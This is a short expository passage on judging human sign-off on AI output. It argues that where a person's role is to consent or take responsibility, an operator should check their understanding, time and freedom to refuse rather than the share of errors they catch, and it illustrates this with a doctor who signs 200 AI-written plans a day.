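When a person's role is to consent or to take responsibility, an operator should check whether they understood what they were approving, had enough time to consider it and could refuse without penalty. The share of errors the person catches is the wrong test for that role. For example, a doctor who must sign 200 AI-written plans a day is blamed for them but has little control over what they contain.
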